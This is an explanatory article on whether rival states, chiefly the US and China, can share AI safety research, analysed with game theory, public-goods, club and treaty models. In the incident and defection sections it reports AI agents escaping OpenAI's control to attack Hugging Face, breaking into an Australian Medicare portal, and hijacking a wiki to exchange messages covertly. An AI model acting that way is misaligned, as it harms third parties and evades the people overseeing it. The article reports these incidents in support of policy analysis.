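# International cooperation on shared AI safety research between competing states

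## What rival states could share, and what defecting would mean

In international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, states share technical work on how to make AI systems behave as intended, test them for dangers, and check what others do with them. The hardest case is the United States and China, which lead the field and compete in it. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that both want a decisive advantage, while American technology executives and a former Chinese ambassador to Washington call for some cooperation.

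Two firms in the same country can enforce a contract in court, but no court has the power to make the United States or China keep an agreement to share research. Either state could collect its rival's results and send none back, or use those results to pull ahead. A lasting agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state keeps it because it benefits more from keeping it than from breaking it.

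### What there is to share

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides safety research into four areas: assessing how likely and how severe a harm is, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. Experts from the two countries can evidently agree on what needs studying, but whether rival states could share the results depends on what those results are.

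One method is data filtering. Before training a language model, a developer can remove passages that would help with biological weapons from the enormous body of text the model will learn from. Casper and colleagues rate this filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Tests for dangerous capabilities show whether a model needs such precautions. In a typical uplift study, researchers give two groups the same task, such as planning a laboratory procedure that a weapon-maker would need, but let only one group use the model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it.

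Incident reports record what went wrong outside the laboratory, and other developers can use them to look for the same weaknesses in their own systems. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack in August, but OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

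A verification tool checks a claim that someone else makes about a system. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of a procedure that checks a developer's claim to have trained a model on a particular dataset. If two states agreed to filter their training data, such a tool could help each check that the other had done so.

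Some safety research is awkward to share with a rival state because it also makes AI models more capable. This side effect is usually called capability spillover, and when it is large, sharing the research also helps the rival compete. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This curbs harmful answers but also improves the model's performance.

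### Why a state might want a safer rival

AI accidents can cross borders. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal for health statistics and opened public and non-public files. The harm seems to have been slight. In *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026), the Australian prime minister said the agent was believed at that point to have reached no personal information. Australia and the United States are allies, but the same accident would be more dangerous between rivals, because a government that finds a rival's software inside its systems has to decide whether it got there by mistake or as an attack.

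According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at any intellectual task), and research by a single state could make every country's practice safer. If so, a state can sometimes gain by giving safety research to a rival that sends nothing back.

Misuse is a more mixed case. Criminals who use AI in one country can strike in another, and Bucknall and colleagues cite agreements between the United States and China against cryptocurrency money laundering as an example of rivals cooperating against such groups. But a rival government can also misuse AI itself. An entry in an international incident database, the OECD's *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026), summarises OpenAI's disclosure that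 Chinese officials had used its chatbot in campaigns to threaten dissidents and smear Japan's prime minister. Sharing safeguards with a government does not protect anyone from that government's deliberate misuse. The argument from common danger therefore covers only accidents and private criminals.

Casper and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe much safety research as an area of mutual interest, which competitors can share with little or no loss of competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. But aviation authorities can ground Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and no comparable authority oversees states. Strategic rivalry also makes governments less willing to share risk assessments, danger thresholds and known vulnerabilities, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), and a safety exchange would include all of these.

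Bucknall and colleagues distinguish "coordination", in which states acknowledge common aims but pursue them separately, from "collaboration", in which they work together. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, without any joint effort to act on it. The British and American AI safety institutes collaborated when they jointly tested OpenAI's model o1 before its release. The US-China dialogue of 2026 falls somewhere between the two. The two countries were to share testing methods and create an alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A state can coordinate without giving its partner anything the partner could misuse. Sharing research gives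 a rival the results, so it carries some of the risks of collaboration even if the two sides' scientists never meet.

### Who can use a result, and who can be kept out

Whether a state can demand something in return for a result depends on two properties that economists use to classify goods. A good is *rival in use* if one party's use leaves less for others, which is true of an hour of computing time but not of a theorem. A good is *excludable* if its holder can keep others from using it.

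| | Holder can shut others out | Nobody can shut others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves as much for others** | Members-only test suite; secret result | Published paper |
| **Use leaves less for others** | Computing time on a shared cluster | Free public test server that slows down when crowded |

The published paper is a public good. Any state can read it, including one that has never published anything, so a state can free-ride, benefiting from what others provide while contributing little or nothing. The test suite is a club good. Its members can share it without using it up, and they can exclude a state that does not contribute.

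A secret result is a club good, like the test suite, but with only one member. The state holding it could share it and still know just as much, but it would lose its lead. A lead is rival in use because two states cannot both be ahead. Much of the reluctance to share comes from this difference between the knowledge and the advantage it gives.

A state can publish research it has kept secret, but it cannot make published research secret again. Sharing test suites carries a further risk, because a member could train its models on the questions. Bucknall and colleagues mention the concern that overlap between training data and test data inflates scores, which would make the test unreliable for everyone who uses the results.

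### Sharing as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) explains an equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This makes an equilibrium stable, but it may not be good for anyone.

Suppose that two states, A and B, decide at the same moment whether to share their safety research. Let *v* be what one round of shared research is worth to the state that receives it, and *c* what one round of sharing costs the state that shares, counting staff time, exposed secrets and lost lead. With *v* = 3 and *c* = 1 the payoffs are as follows, A's first:

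| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 2 by sharing and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −1 by sharing and 0 by withholding. Withholding is better by 1, the cost *c*, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both withhold and get 0, although both could have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever sharing has a cost and the research is worth more than that cost.

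Now suppose that each state's research is useless on its own. Each holds half of a verification tool, say, and neither half works without the other. A state that withholds then gets nothing out of its partner's half:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **A withholds** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

This game is a stag hunt. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) retells the story behind the name, in which each of two hunters can be sure of a hare alone, or can go after a much more valuable stag and fail if the other does not come. The game has two equilibria, one where both states share and one where both withhold, because each does best by matching the other. A therefore has reason to withhold only if it doubts that B will share. If A believes that B will share with probability *p*, sharing brings A an average of *pv* − *c*, while withholding brings 0, so A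 should share whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*v*, which here is one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, withholding brings *pv*, which is always more than *pv* − *c*, so A does best to withhold however much it trusts B.

If A gains more from a safer rival than it loses by sharing, A does best to share regardless of what B does, and the dilemma disappears.

Scholars have argued over which game best describes the rivalry between states. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", because the race could lead to war or an uncontrolled system and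 each side would prefer that neither raced. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

Deciding to share research is different from deciding not to build something, so none of this settles the matter for research sharing. The two tables do suggest asking how much a state can do with its rival's research if it gives nothing in return. A state can use its rival's data filter without sharing anything itself. A verification tool is different if each side has to trust it, and Bucknall and colleagues expect that developing such tools together would increase that trust. The same two states could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over methods such as data filters and something closer to a stag hunt over verification.

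When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, a state that withholds today saves 1 but forgoes 2 in every later round if its partner responds by never sharing again. Sharing can then be an equilibrium if both states expect the exchange to continue, care enough about later rounds, and notice when the other stops sharing. Mutual withholding remains an equilibrium too, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

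### Three kinds of defection

The way a state breaks the arrangement affects what its partner can notice. A state may withhold results it promised to send. It may fail to apply the safety measures it agreed to, for instance by training on weapons-related text it had promised to filter out. Or it may divert shared work to gain an advantage. Bucknall and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Evaluators use special techniques to draw out a model's best performance during tests, and a state that learns these techniques could use them to make its own systems more capable.

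A failure to apply safety measures is visible only to someone who can inspect the other side's systems, and diversion can look like ordinary research from outside. Withholding information leaves a gap in what the partner receives, but the partner may not notice if it doesn't know there is anything to send. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about a swarm of its agents that had hijacked a website to exchange messages. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company took months to disclose the intrusion into the Australian portal. These were a company's delays and broke no treaty, but a government with more to hide could presumably keep an incident quiet for longer.

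Several kinds of evidence can help show when sharing holds without an enforcer. Mathematical models can give exact conditions, given assumptions about what states want and what they can see. Laboratory experiments and simulation games test how people make similar choices for much smaller stakes. Rivals have shared safety knowledge about other technologies in the past, and engineers can judge which research reveals the least and which promises a partner could check. Governments' actions on AI so far are also evidence, but as of 2025 the American and Chinese governments, the pair that matters most, had cooperated little. Bucknall and colleagues found much less cooperation between them than between the two countries' researchers or companies. No study has observed a full sharing regime between AI rivals.

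## Public-goods models: why each state does too little

In the games so far, a state could only share or withhold its research. A state also has to decide how much safety research to do, and it can do too little without breaking any agreement. If it publishes what it finds, its rival gets the benefit for free. A government that counts only its own benefit will therefore fund too little of the work.

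### Samuelson's condition

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a group should want. His two-and-a-half-page argument drew strong criticism, but it led to a large body of research, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009).

A loaf of bread benefits only the buyer who eats it, but everyone uses the same unit of a public good, so its benefits to each person are added together. Under Samuelson's condition, a group has the right amount of a public good when the last unit's total benefit to all members equals its cost.

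The voluntary-contribution model shows why states acting separately miss this point. Suppose that two states, A and B, publish all their safety research, and let *G* be the total. One more unit is worth 10 − *G* to each state, so research is worth less the more of it there already is. Each unit costs 4, and the state that produces it pays the whole cost. Acting alone, a state continues until one more unit is worth only what it costs:

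10 − *G* = 4, so *G* = 6

Samuelson's condition adds the two states' benefits:

(10 − *G*) + (10 − *G*) = 4, so *G* = 8

The seventh and eighth units are worth more than 4 to the two states together but less than 4 to either one, so neither state pays for them.

Suppose the two states agree to produce four units each. The total benefit of *G* units to each state is 10*G* − *G*²/2, so eight units are worth 48 to each. Each pays 16 for its four units and keeps 32. If A cuts its contribution from four units to two, it saves 8 and loses only 6 in benefit, which leaves A with 34 and B with 26. B has the same incentive, and if both act on it, they are back at six units, with 30 each if they split the cost equally.

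The model determines that the two states produce six units in total, but not how many each produces. Three units each is an equilibrium, but so is B producing all six and keeping 18 while A produces none and keeps 42. Each state therefore has a reason to wait and see whether the other will start.

The result is worse when a research project must be funded in full or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob and Sally, who would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. The station is worth building, but whoever built it alone would lose 50, and each would rather the other paid, so it isn't built. A large test facility that neither state would fund alone could go unbuilt for the same reason.

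### When one state cares more

Now suppose that A worries more about AI accidents, so that one more unit is worth 12 − *G* to A and still 10 − *G* to B. A continues until *G* = 8. Another unit is then worth only 2 to B, so B produces nothing. The two states' combined benefit after costs is highest when (12 − *G*) + (10 − *G*) = 4, which gives *G* = 9. At *G* = 8, A keeps 32 after costs, while B keeps 48 because it values the research less and leaves all of it to A.

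Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, used this reasoning to explain why large allies seemed to pay for the defence of small ones. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Once Big Atlantis has bought the defence it wants for itself, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have paid for, so it buys none. In NATO in 1964, the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share of national product spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be an exact match between the two rankings. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* found no evidence of this pattern for 1990–99, although its model predicted that the imbalance would return.

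Olson and Zeckhauser thought it was a weak threat for an ally to say it would stop contributing unless others did, because the ally that values the common good most also loses most by withholding it. If A has told the world how much it fears an AI catastrophe, it would have trouble convincing B that it is about to stop working on safety.

Portugal was an exception in the NATO figures. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7% on defence, the second-highest share. The troops it raised to fight an independence movement in Angola also counted towards NATO's strength. Countries contribute more when they also get a benefit of their own from contributing. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that suspicion among allies could make an alliance's forces larger, since each ally would also be arming against the others.

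Much AI safety research brings private benefits of this kind. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that companies work hard to stop their chatbots from inventing facts because success would give them a better product to sell. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no comparable advantage. Exploratory research is also expensive at the start, and much of its benefit goes to competitors. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, but he also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

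A government can use grants to fund research that its companies neglect. No higher authority does the same for governments, so the shortfall between states should be largest in research with little commercial use. The safety work that a state would do anyway often makes its systems more useful, which is a reason not to share it with a rival. Other safety work would be safer to share, but each state would rather let the other do it.

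Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy was to split the cost of each additional unit in proportion to its value to each member. In the example, the last unit costs 4, of which A would pay 3 and B would pay 1. At those prices, A wants more research until 12 − *G* = 3 and B wants more until 10 − *G* = 1, so both want *G* = 9. NATO members paid for shared pipelines and depots by agreed percentages, and the smaller members tended to pay a larger share of their national income than the big ones did, the reverse of the pattern for defence as a whole.

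B would refuse to pay a quarter of the cost of all nine units, since it already gets eight of them for free. It would gain only if cost-sharing started with the ninth unit. Even then, B has a reason to understate what the research is worth to it, and A can't make B pay. NATO's members were also allies who could see whether a pipeline existed. A state would find it much harder to tell whether its rival had spent the promised sum on safety research.

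### Sum, best shot and weakest link

All of this assumes that the two states' contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good often don't. On a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, so the protection everyone gets equals the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule. Under his best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If one country can divert an asteroid, a second country's less capable missile adds nothing.

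The same benefits and costs give very different results under the three rules. In the table, *G* is the amount of the good that the states get, which is not always the sum of what they produce. "Equal states" both value another unit at 10 − *G*, and "A cares more" means that A values it at 12 − *G*.

| Rule | Equal states, acting separately | Equal states, joint best | A cares more, acting separately | A cares more, joint best |
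|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| **Best shot** | 6 | 8 | 8 or 6 | 9 |
| **Weakest link** | any level up to 6 | 6 | any level up to 6 | 7 |

Under the best-shot rule, one state does all the work because anything the second state did would be wasted. The state that does the work need not be the one that cares more. If B has already produced six units, A gets a benefit of 54 without producing any, whereas producing eight units itself would leave it with only 32. The table therefore gives two possible outcomes.

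Under the weakest-link rule, neither state can free-ride, because a unit counts only if both states produce it. Each therefore produces as many units as it expects the other to produce, up to six. They may get stuck at two because each expects the other to produce only two. This is the stag hunt again, with more than two levels to choose from.

Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in the laboratory and found, as expected, that people free-rode most under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule. But weakest-link cooperation is vulnerable to uncertainty. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) had groups try to reach a target without knowing exactly where it lay. This hurt cooperation more under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because nobody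 could make up for one member's low contribution. States face similar uncertainty, since nobody knows how much safeguarding an advanced AI system needs.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the same distinctions to global problems in *Why Cooperate?*. He used the term "single best effort" for a good that one state or a few can supply. One of his examples is defence against asteroids. Protection would be worth more to each country able to provide it than it costs, so any of them would gain by paying for it alone. It can still be undersupplied, because each country's leaders would rather another country paid.

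### Discovery and application

Discovering a safety method seems to be a best-shot good, and applying it a weakest-link good. Once one laboratory has worked out how to filter dangerous material from training data and published the method, a second laboratory adds little by rediscovering it. But if one developer skips the filtering, its model could help someone make a weapon that harms people everywhere.

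Discovery only partly fits the best-shot rule. Nobody knows in advance which approach will work, so several teams trying different ideas have a better chance than one. Trout also notes that much safety research makes small improvements to established techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Improvements by different teams can add up, which fits the sum rule. A verification tool that both sides must trust is closer to a weakest-link good even while researchers are still developing it.

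Application is not a pure weakest-link good either. Suppose that each state's AI systems have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that would reach both countries. The chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If A makes its own systems perfectly safe, the chance falls to 10%, so A's effort helps even if B does nothing. But A cannot lower the risk any further by itself, and its effort helps less when B's systems are more dangerous. If B's systems had a 90% chance of causing a disaster, the same effort by A would lower the total only from 91% to 90%.

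The distinction between discovery and application is still useful despite these objections. A state that fears AI accidents can fund discovery without waiting for its rival, and the two can avoid duplicating work by agreeing on who studies what. But the results have to be applied in every state whose developers build systems capable of serious harm across borders. Many countries can be left out, just as efforts to limit climate change can succeed without the smallest emitters. For the most capable models, at least the United States and China must take part. More states must take part when a developer publishes a model's weights, because people anywhere can then run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

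The state that cares more may also have to help pay for safety in the other country. In the weakest-link case where A values safeguards at 12 − *G* and B at 10 − *G*, B stops at six units, and A has no reason to go further. If A gives B a method that halves B's cost from 4 to 2 per unit, B is willing to go to eight units, which is also A's stopping point. If both do so, A's net benefit rises from 30 to 32. A should therefore give the method away, and ask for nothing in return, whenever doing so costs it less than 2.

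### Free-riding or the race

Losing its lead could easily harm A by more than 2. The contribution models leave this out because in them A benefits when B gets safer and is not harmed when B gets ahead. Real rivals may do too little both because they free-ride on each other's caution and because they are competing for a prize, and it would help to know which matters more.

Gan (2026) tried to separate the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model has three AI laboratories in one country, which choose how fast to develop, not how much research to share. Each sets its speed by deciding what fraction of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value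 of all three, and arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

Gan took several numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumed that racing laboratories use 50% of their computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, and that the prize is half of what the industry could gain. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. These inputs are illustrative, and Gan does not present them as estimates of the real risk.

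A laboratory that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25% from getting its reward sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in all. It counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because the other two laboratories bear the rest. It therefore keeps speeding up until the danger added per month saved reaches three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe summed over the whole period. Under a common rule that set one pace for all three, all the danger would count but the prize would not, since one of them wins it whatever the pace. The laboratories would then stop speeding up when the danger added per month saved reached 0.25%.

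Gan then removed each force separately:

| | Danger accepted per month saved | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race with both forces** | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| **No contest for the prize** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| **Each laboratory counts all the danger it adds** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. Removing free-riding on the shared danger first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards brings the remaining 39% of the reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every private gain from speed, including the prize, three times the weight it would otherwise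 have. Removing either force therefore also weakens the other. The contest accounts for 65% of the reduction when averaged over the two orders.

That average depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the contest's average share fell to 44%, so free-riding became the larger part. Much of this result comes from the method. Gan assumed that laboratories race at 50% and attributed to the contest whatever the other forces could not explain. A lower chance of catastrophe leaves less for the contest to explain, and below about 12% the other forces explain the racing without it. The calibration is good evidence that the two forces reinforce each other, but much weaker evidence about the size of either.

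Gan's model does not include sharing, but one of its results is relevant to it. Suppose that safety research becomes 25% more productive, as it might if laboratories could use each other's results. If the laboratories kept racing at the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by spending 61% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Better safety research reduced the risk for every productivity increase that Gan tried, but the faster race cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

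*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The model doesn't include research sharing. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which would harm both states equally. Pausing is safe but makes a state more likely to lose the race. The paper measures the harm from losing control, *C*, relative to the value of winning safely, which it sets at 1.

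Suppose two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a small lead makes victory likely. By the paper's formulas, if *C* is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, because it would rather lose the race than risk the catastrophe. Between these thresholds, each does best to match the other, so they could both pause or both race. If luck matters more in the race (the paper's uncertainty parameter doubles from 0.1 to 0.2), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because pausing then reduces a state's chance of winning by less.

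A large enough shared danger can make restraint in each state's own interest, even without an agreement or an enforcer. The contribution model gives a similar result. If each state valued another unit of safety research at 100 − *G* instead of 10 − *G*, the two would produce 96 units separately and 98 together. The shortfall would still be two units, but that is about 2% of the best total instead of 25%. Olson and Zeckhauser similarly noted that Britain did not cut back its war effort between 1941 and 1944, even as the United States added more and more strength to the Allied side.

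The key factor is how great a danger governments perceive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that they increasingly take the danger seriously, citing opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. But a government can found an institute without believing that a catastrophe would be several times worse than losing to its rival. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper also assumes that both states judge the danger alike. When one state is ahead, the paper's model allows an outcome in which the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it.

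Pausing reduces a state's chance of winning, while sharing safety research does so only to the extent that the research helps a rival compete. A test of dangerous capabilities may help a rival very little, but a training technique may help it a great deal. Competition should therefore explain less of the shortfall in research sharing than it does of the shortfall in Gan's race, at least for results with little capability spillover. The main obstacle to sharing those results is ordinary free-riding, which states can sometimes prevent by excluding non-contributors.

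## Club-goods models: sharing inside a group that can shut others out

A state that free-rides on published research might contribute if it could get the research only by contributing. Economists call a group that shares a good only with its contributors a club.

The American economist James Buchanan started the theory with *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), which covered the range between the wholly private and wholly public goods that Samuelson had dealt with. One of his examples was a swimming pool, which may cost more than it is worth to any one person, but a group can split the bill. Each new member lowers what the others pay but makes the pool more crowded. The club is the right size when the saving from one more member just offsets the extra crowding. A purely public good never gets crowded, so the best club for it would include everyone.

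Samuelson thought that people would hide how much they valued a public good to avoid paying for it. According to *James Buchanan* (Marciano, 2021), Buchanan expected this only in large groups, where each person takes the others' behaviour as given. In a small group, people adapt to what the others do and can often cooperate without a government. Few states develop the most capable AI systems, so if Buchanan was right, they may be able to cooperate on safety research without an authority above them.

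The risk of leaks, rather than crowding, can limit the size of a research club, because each new member has staff who could leak the results and computers that a thief could break into. Suppose a joint research programme costs 60 a year, split equally, and each new member adds a risk of leaks that costs every existing member 4 a year. A second member saves the first one 30. A third cuts each share from 30 to 20, and a fourth from 20 to 15. A fifth would cut it only from 15 to 12, saving each existing member 3 but adding 4 in leak costs, so the club stops at four. If better security halved the cost of leaks, admitting a fifth member would be worthwhile.

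Real members differ from one another. A state with strong laboratories brings results as well as money, which is a reason to admit it. But if that state is also the rival the others want to keep the research from, no security measure helps, because admitting it gives it the research.

### When outsiders get part of the benefit

Exclusion gives a state a reason to contribute only if it works. Let *L* be the fraction of the benefit that an outsider still obtains, through publication, open release or espionage. In each round, a member receives research worth *v* and pays *c* to share its own, while an outsider receives *Lv* and pays nothing. Joining therefore pays when *v* − *c* is at least *Lv*, which is the same as

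(1 − *L*)*v* ≥ *c*

With *v* = 4 and *c* = 2, a member keeps 2. An outsider gets 1 if a quarter of the benefit leaks and 3 if three quarters does, so the club holds together only while *L* is at most one half. The club is much more robust when sharing takes less from its members. If *c* were 0.4, the club would survive until *L* reached 0.9.

The condition assumes that the club can tell who has contributed. A member that sends worthless results and keeps its good ones gets *v* without incurring *c*. A state could also join, collect what it wants and leave. O'Keefe (2024) warns in *Chips for Peace*, a proposal for an American-led club on AI, that a state must not be able to break the agreement and walk away with shared computing power or model weights. A club can switch off computing power that it hosts, but it cannot take back research results it has shared. An expelled state loses only the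 results that the club has yet to produce, so the club needs a steady supply of new ones.

Some kinds of safety research are much easier to keep inside a club than others, and secrecy does more damage to some than to others:

| | How an outsider might still benefit | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared test facility** | Hardly at all, since the hosts control entry | Little |
| **Test questions** | Theft, or a leak by a member | Outsiders cannot check the scores |
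| **Incident reports** | News coverage, or accounts by the victims | Outsiders keep the same weaknesses |
| **Data-filtering method** | A published paper, or a researcher who changes jobs | Fewer developers filter their data |
| **Verification tool** | Inspecting a copy | A state that cannot examine the tool will not trust it |

Test questions suit a club best, since publication would spoil them. A data-filtering method is a poor fit because a competent laboratory may be able to reproduce it from a short description. Members also want outsiders to use the method, since safeguards against catastrophe are partly a weakest-link good. Rivals can also learn from a model without seeing any research, by training their own systems on its answers. The United States and China are already in dispute over this practice.

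Secrecy also reduces the number of people looking for mistakes. Suppose *L* is 0.6 when members publish freely. With *v* = 4, a member then receives only 1.6 more than an outsider, which does not cover a cost of 2. If secrecy cuts *L* to 0.3 but undetected errors lower *v* to 3, the difference rises to 2.1 and the club survives, though each member's gain after the cost is 1 instead of 2. If *v* falls to 2.5, the difference is 1.75 and the club fails despite the lower leakage.

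### Why voluntary groups tend to stay small

Economists who study treaties ask whether a whole coalition would last, as well as whether one state gains by joining. A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied this test to self-enforcing treaties and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource.

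He gave a worked example in *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each gains 10 from every unit of pollution that any of them removes, and pays *q*²/8 to remove *q* units itself. A country acting alone stops at 40 units, where one more would cost it 10. Countries that sign a treaty count one another's benefits too, so each member of a group of two removes 80 units, each member of a group of three removes 120, and so on. The FAO report gives these net benefits:

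| Countries in the treaty | Each member | Each outsider | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| **2** | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| **3** | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| **4** | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| **10** | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When two countries have signed the treaty, an outsider gets 4,600 whether or not it joins, and Barrett assumes that it joins. Once three have signed, an outsider gets 6,200 and would get only 5,600 as the fourth member, so it stays out. The treaty therefore stops at three countries and achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

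The reason is that when one country leaves, the remaining members reduce their own efforts because they have one fewer country to benefit, and the leaver suffers no other punishment. In a treaty of *k* countries, leaving saves a country 200(*k*² − 1) in costs and loses it 800(*k* − 1) in benefits. The saving exceeds the loss whenever *k* is more than three. A harsher response, such as abandoning the treaty altogether, would deter leaving more strongly but would also hurt the remaining members, so they have little reason to follow through.

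The number three depends on the assumptions. With other cost and benefit curves in the FAO report, a stable treaty can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. When there are many countries, though, large treaties appear only where cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway. Barrett (1998) found in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that three countries can be too many for some problems, while even 200 is a small number for others. The 1994 model also assumes that members do everything that would benefit the group. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, let members cooperate only partly and found that a small coalition can then grow large. Their model has a trade-off between agreements with few members that demand a lot and agreements with many members that demand little.

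Barrett's result is less discouraging for the United States and China, because with only two countries, both sign. With the same numbers, each would get 600 alone and 800 under a treaty, and either would fall back to 600 by leaving. Small coalitions are a problem for treaties that need dozens of states, which might include one on published model weights, but two states may be enough for much of the research on the most capable systems.

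The model also assumes that members do what they promised. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, note that "self-enforcing" in this literature refers to stable membership, and that most of the models leave out how the rules are enforced among members. In the contribution model, either of two states could gain by promising four units and secretly producing two. Barrett's treaty of two is stable because the model excludes such cheating, which is a greater danger between two rivals than a refusal to join.

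In a later FAO chapter, *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, Barrett compared the theory with real treaties. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 had four parties and worked. Canada and Japan gave up hunting seals at sea in return for a share of the pelts that Russia and the United States took on land. Any party could respond to a violation by ending the whole treaty, which would have returned all four to wasteful, unrestricted hunting. Barrett also quotes a judgement that fisheries agreements had done better at joint research than at limiting catches. This is a hopeful sign for sharing AI safety research, which is a smaller concession for a state than slowing down its AI industry. The comparison is limited, however, because fish surveys gave no country a military advantage, while AI safety research might.

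### Penalties for staying out

A club can grow if it makes outsiders worse off in some other way. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that countries with a minimum price on carbon emissions should put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries without one, regardless of the goods' carbon content. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so that countries have a trade reason to join when the climate benefits alone are not enough.

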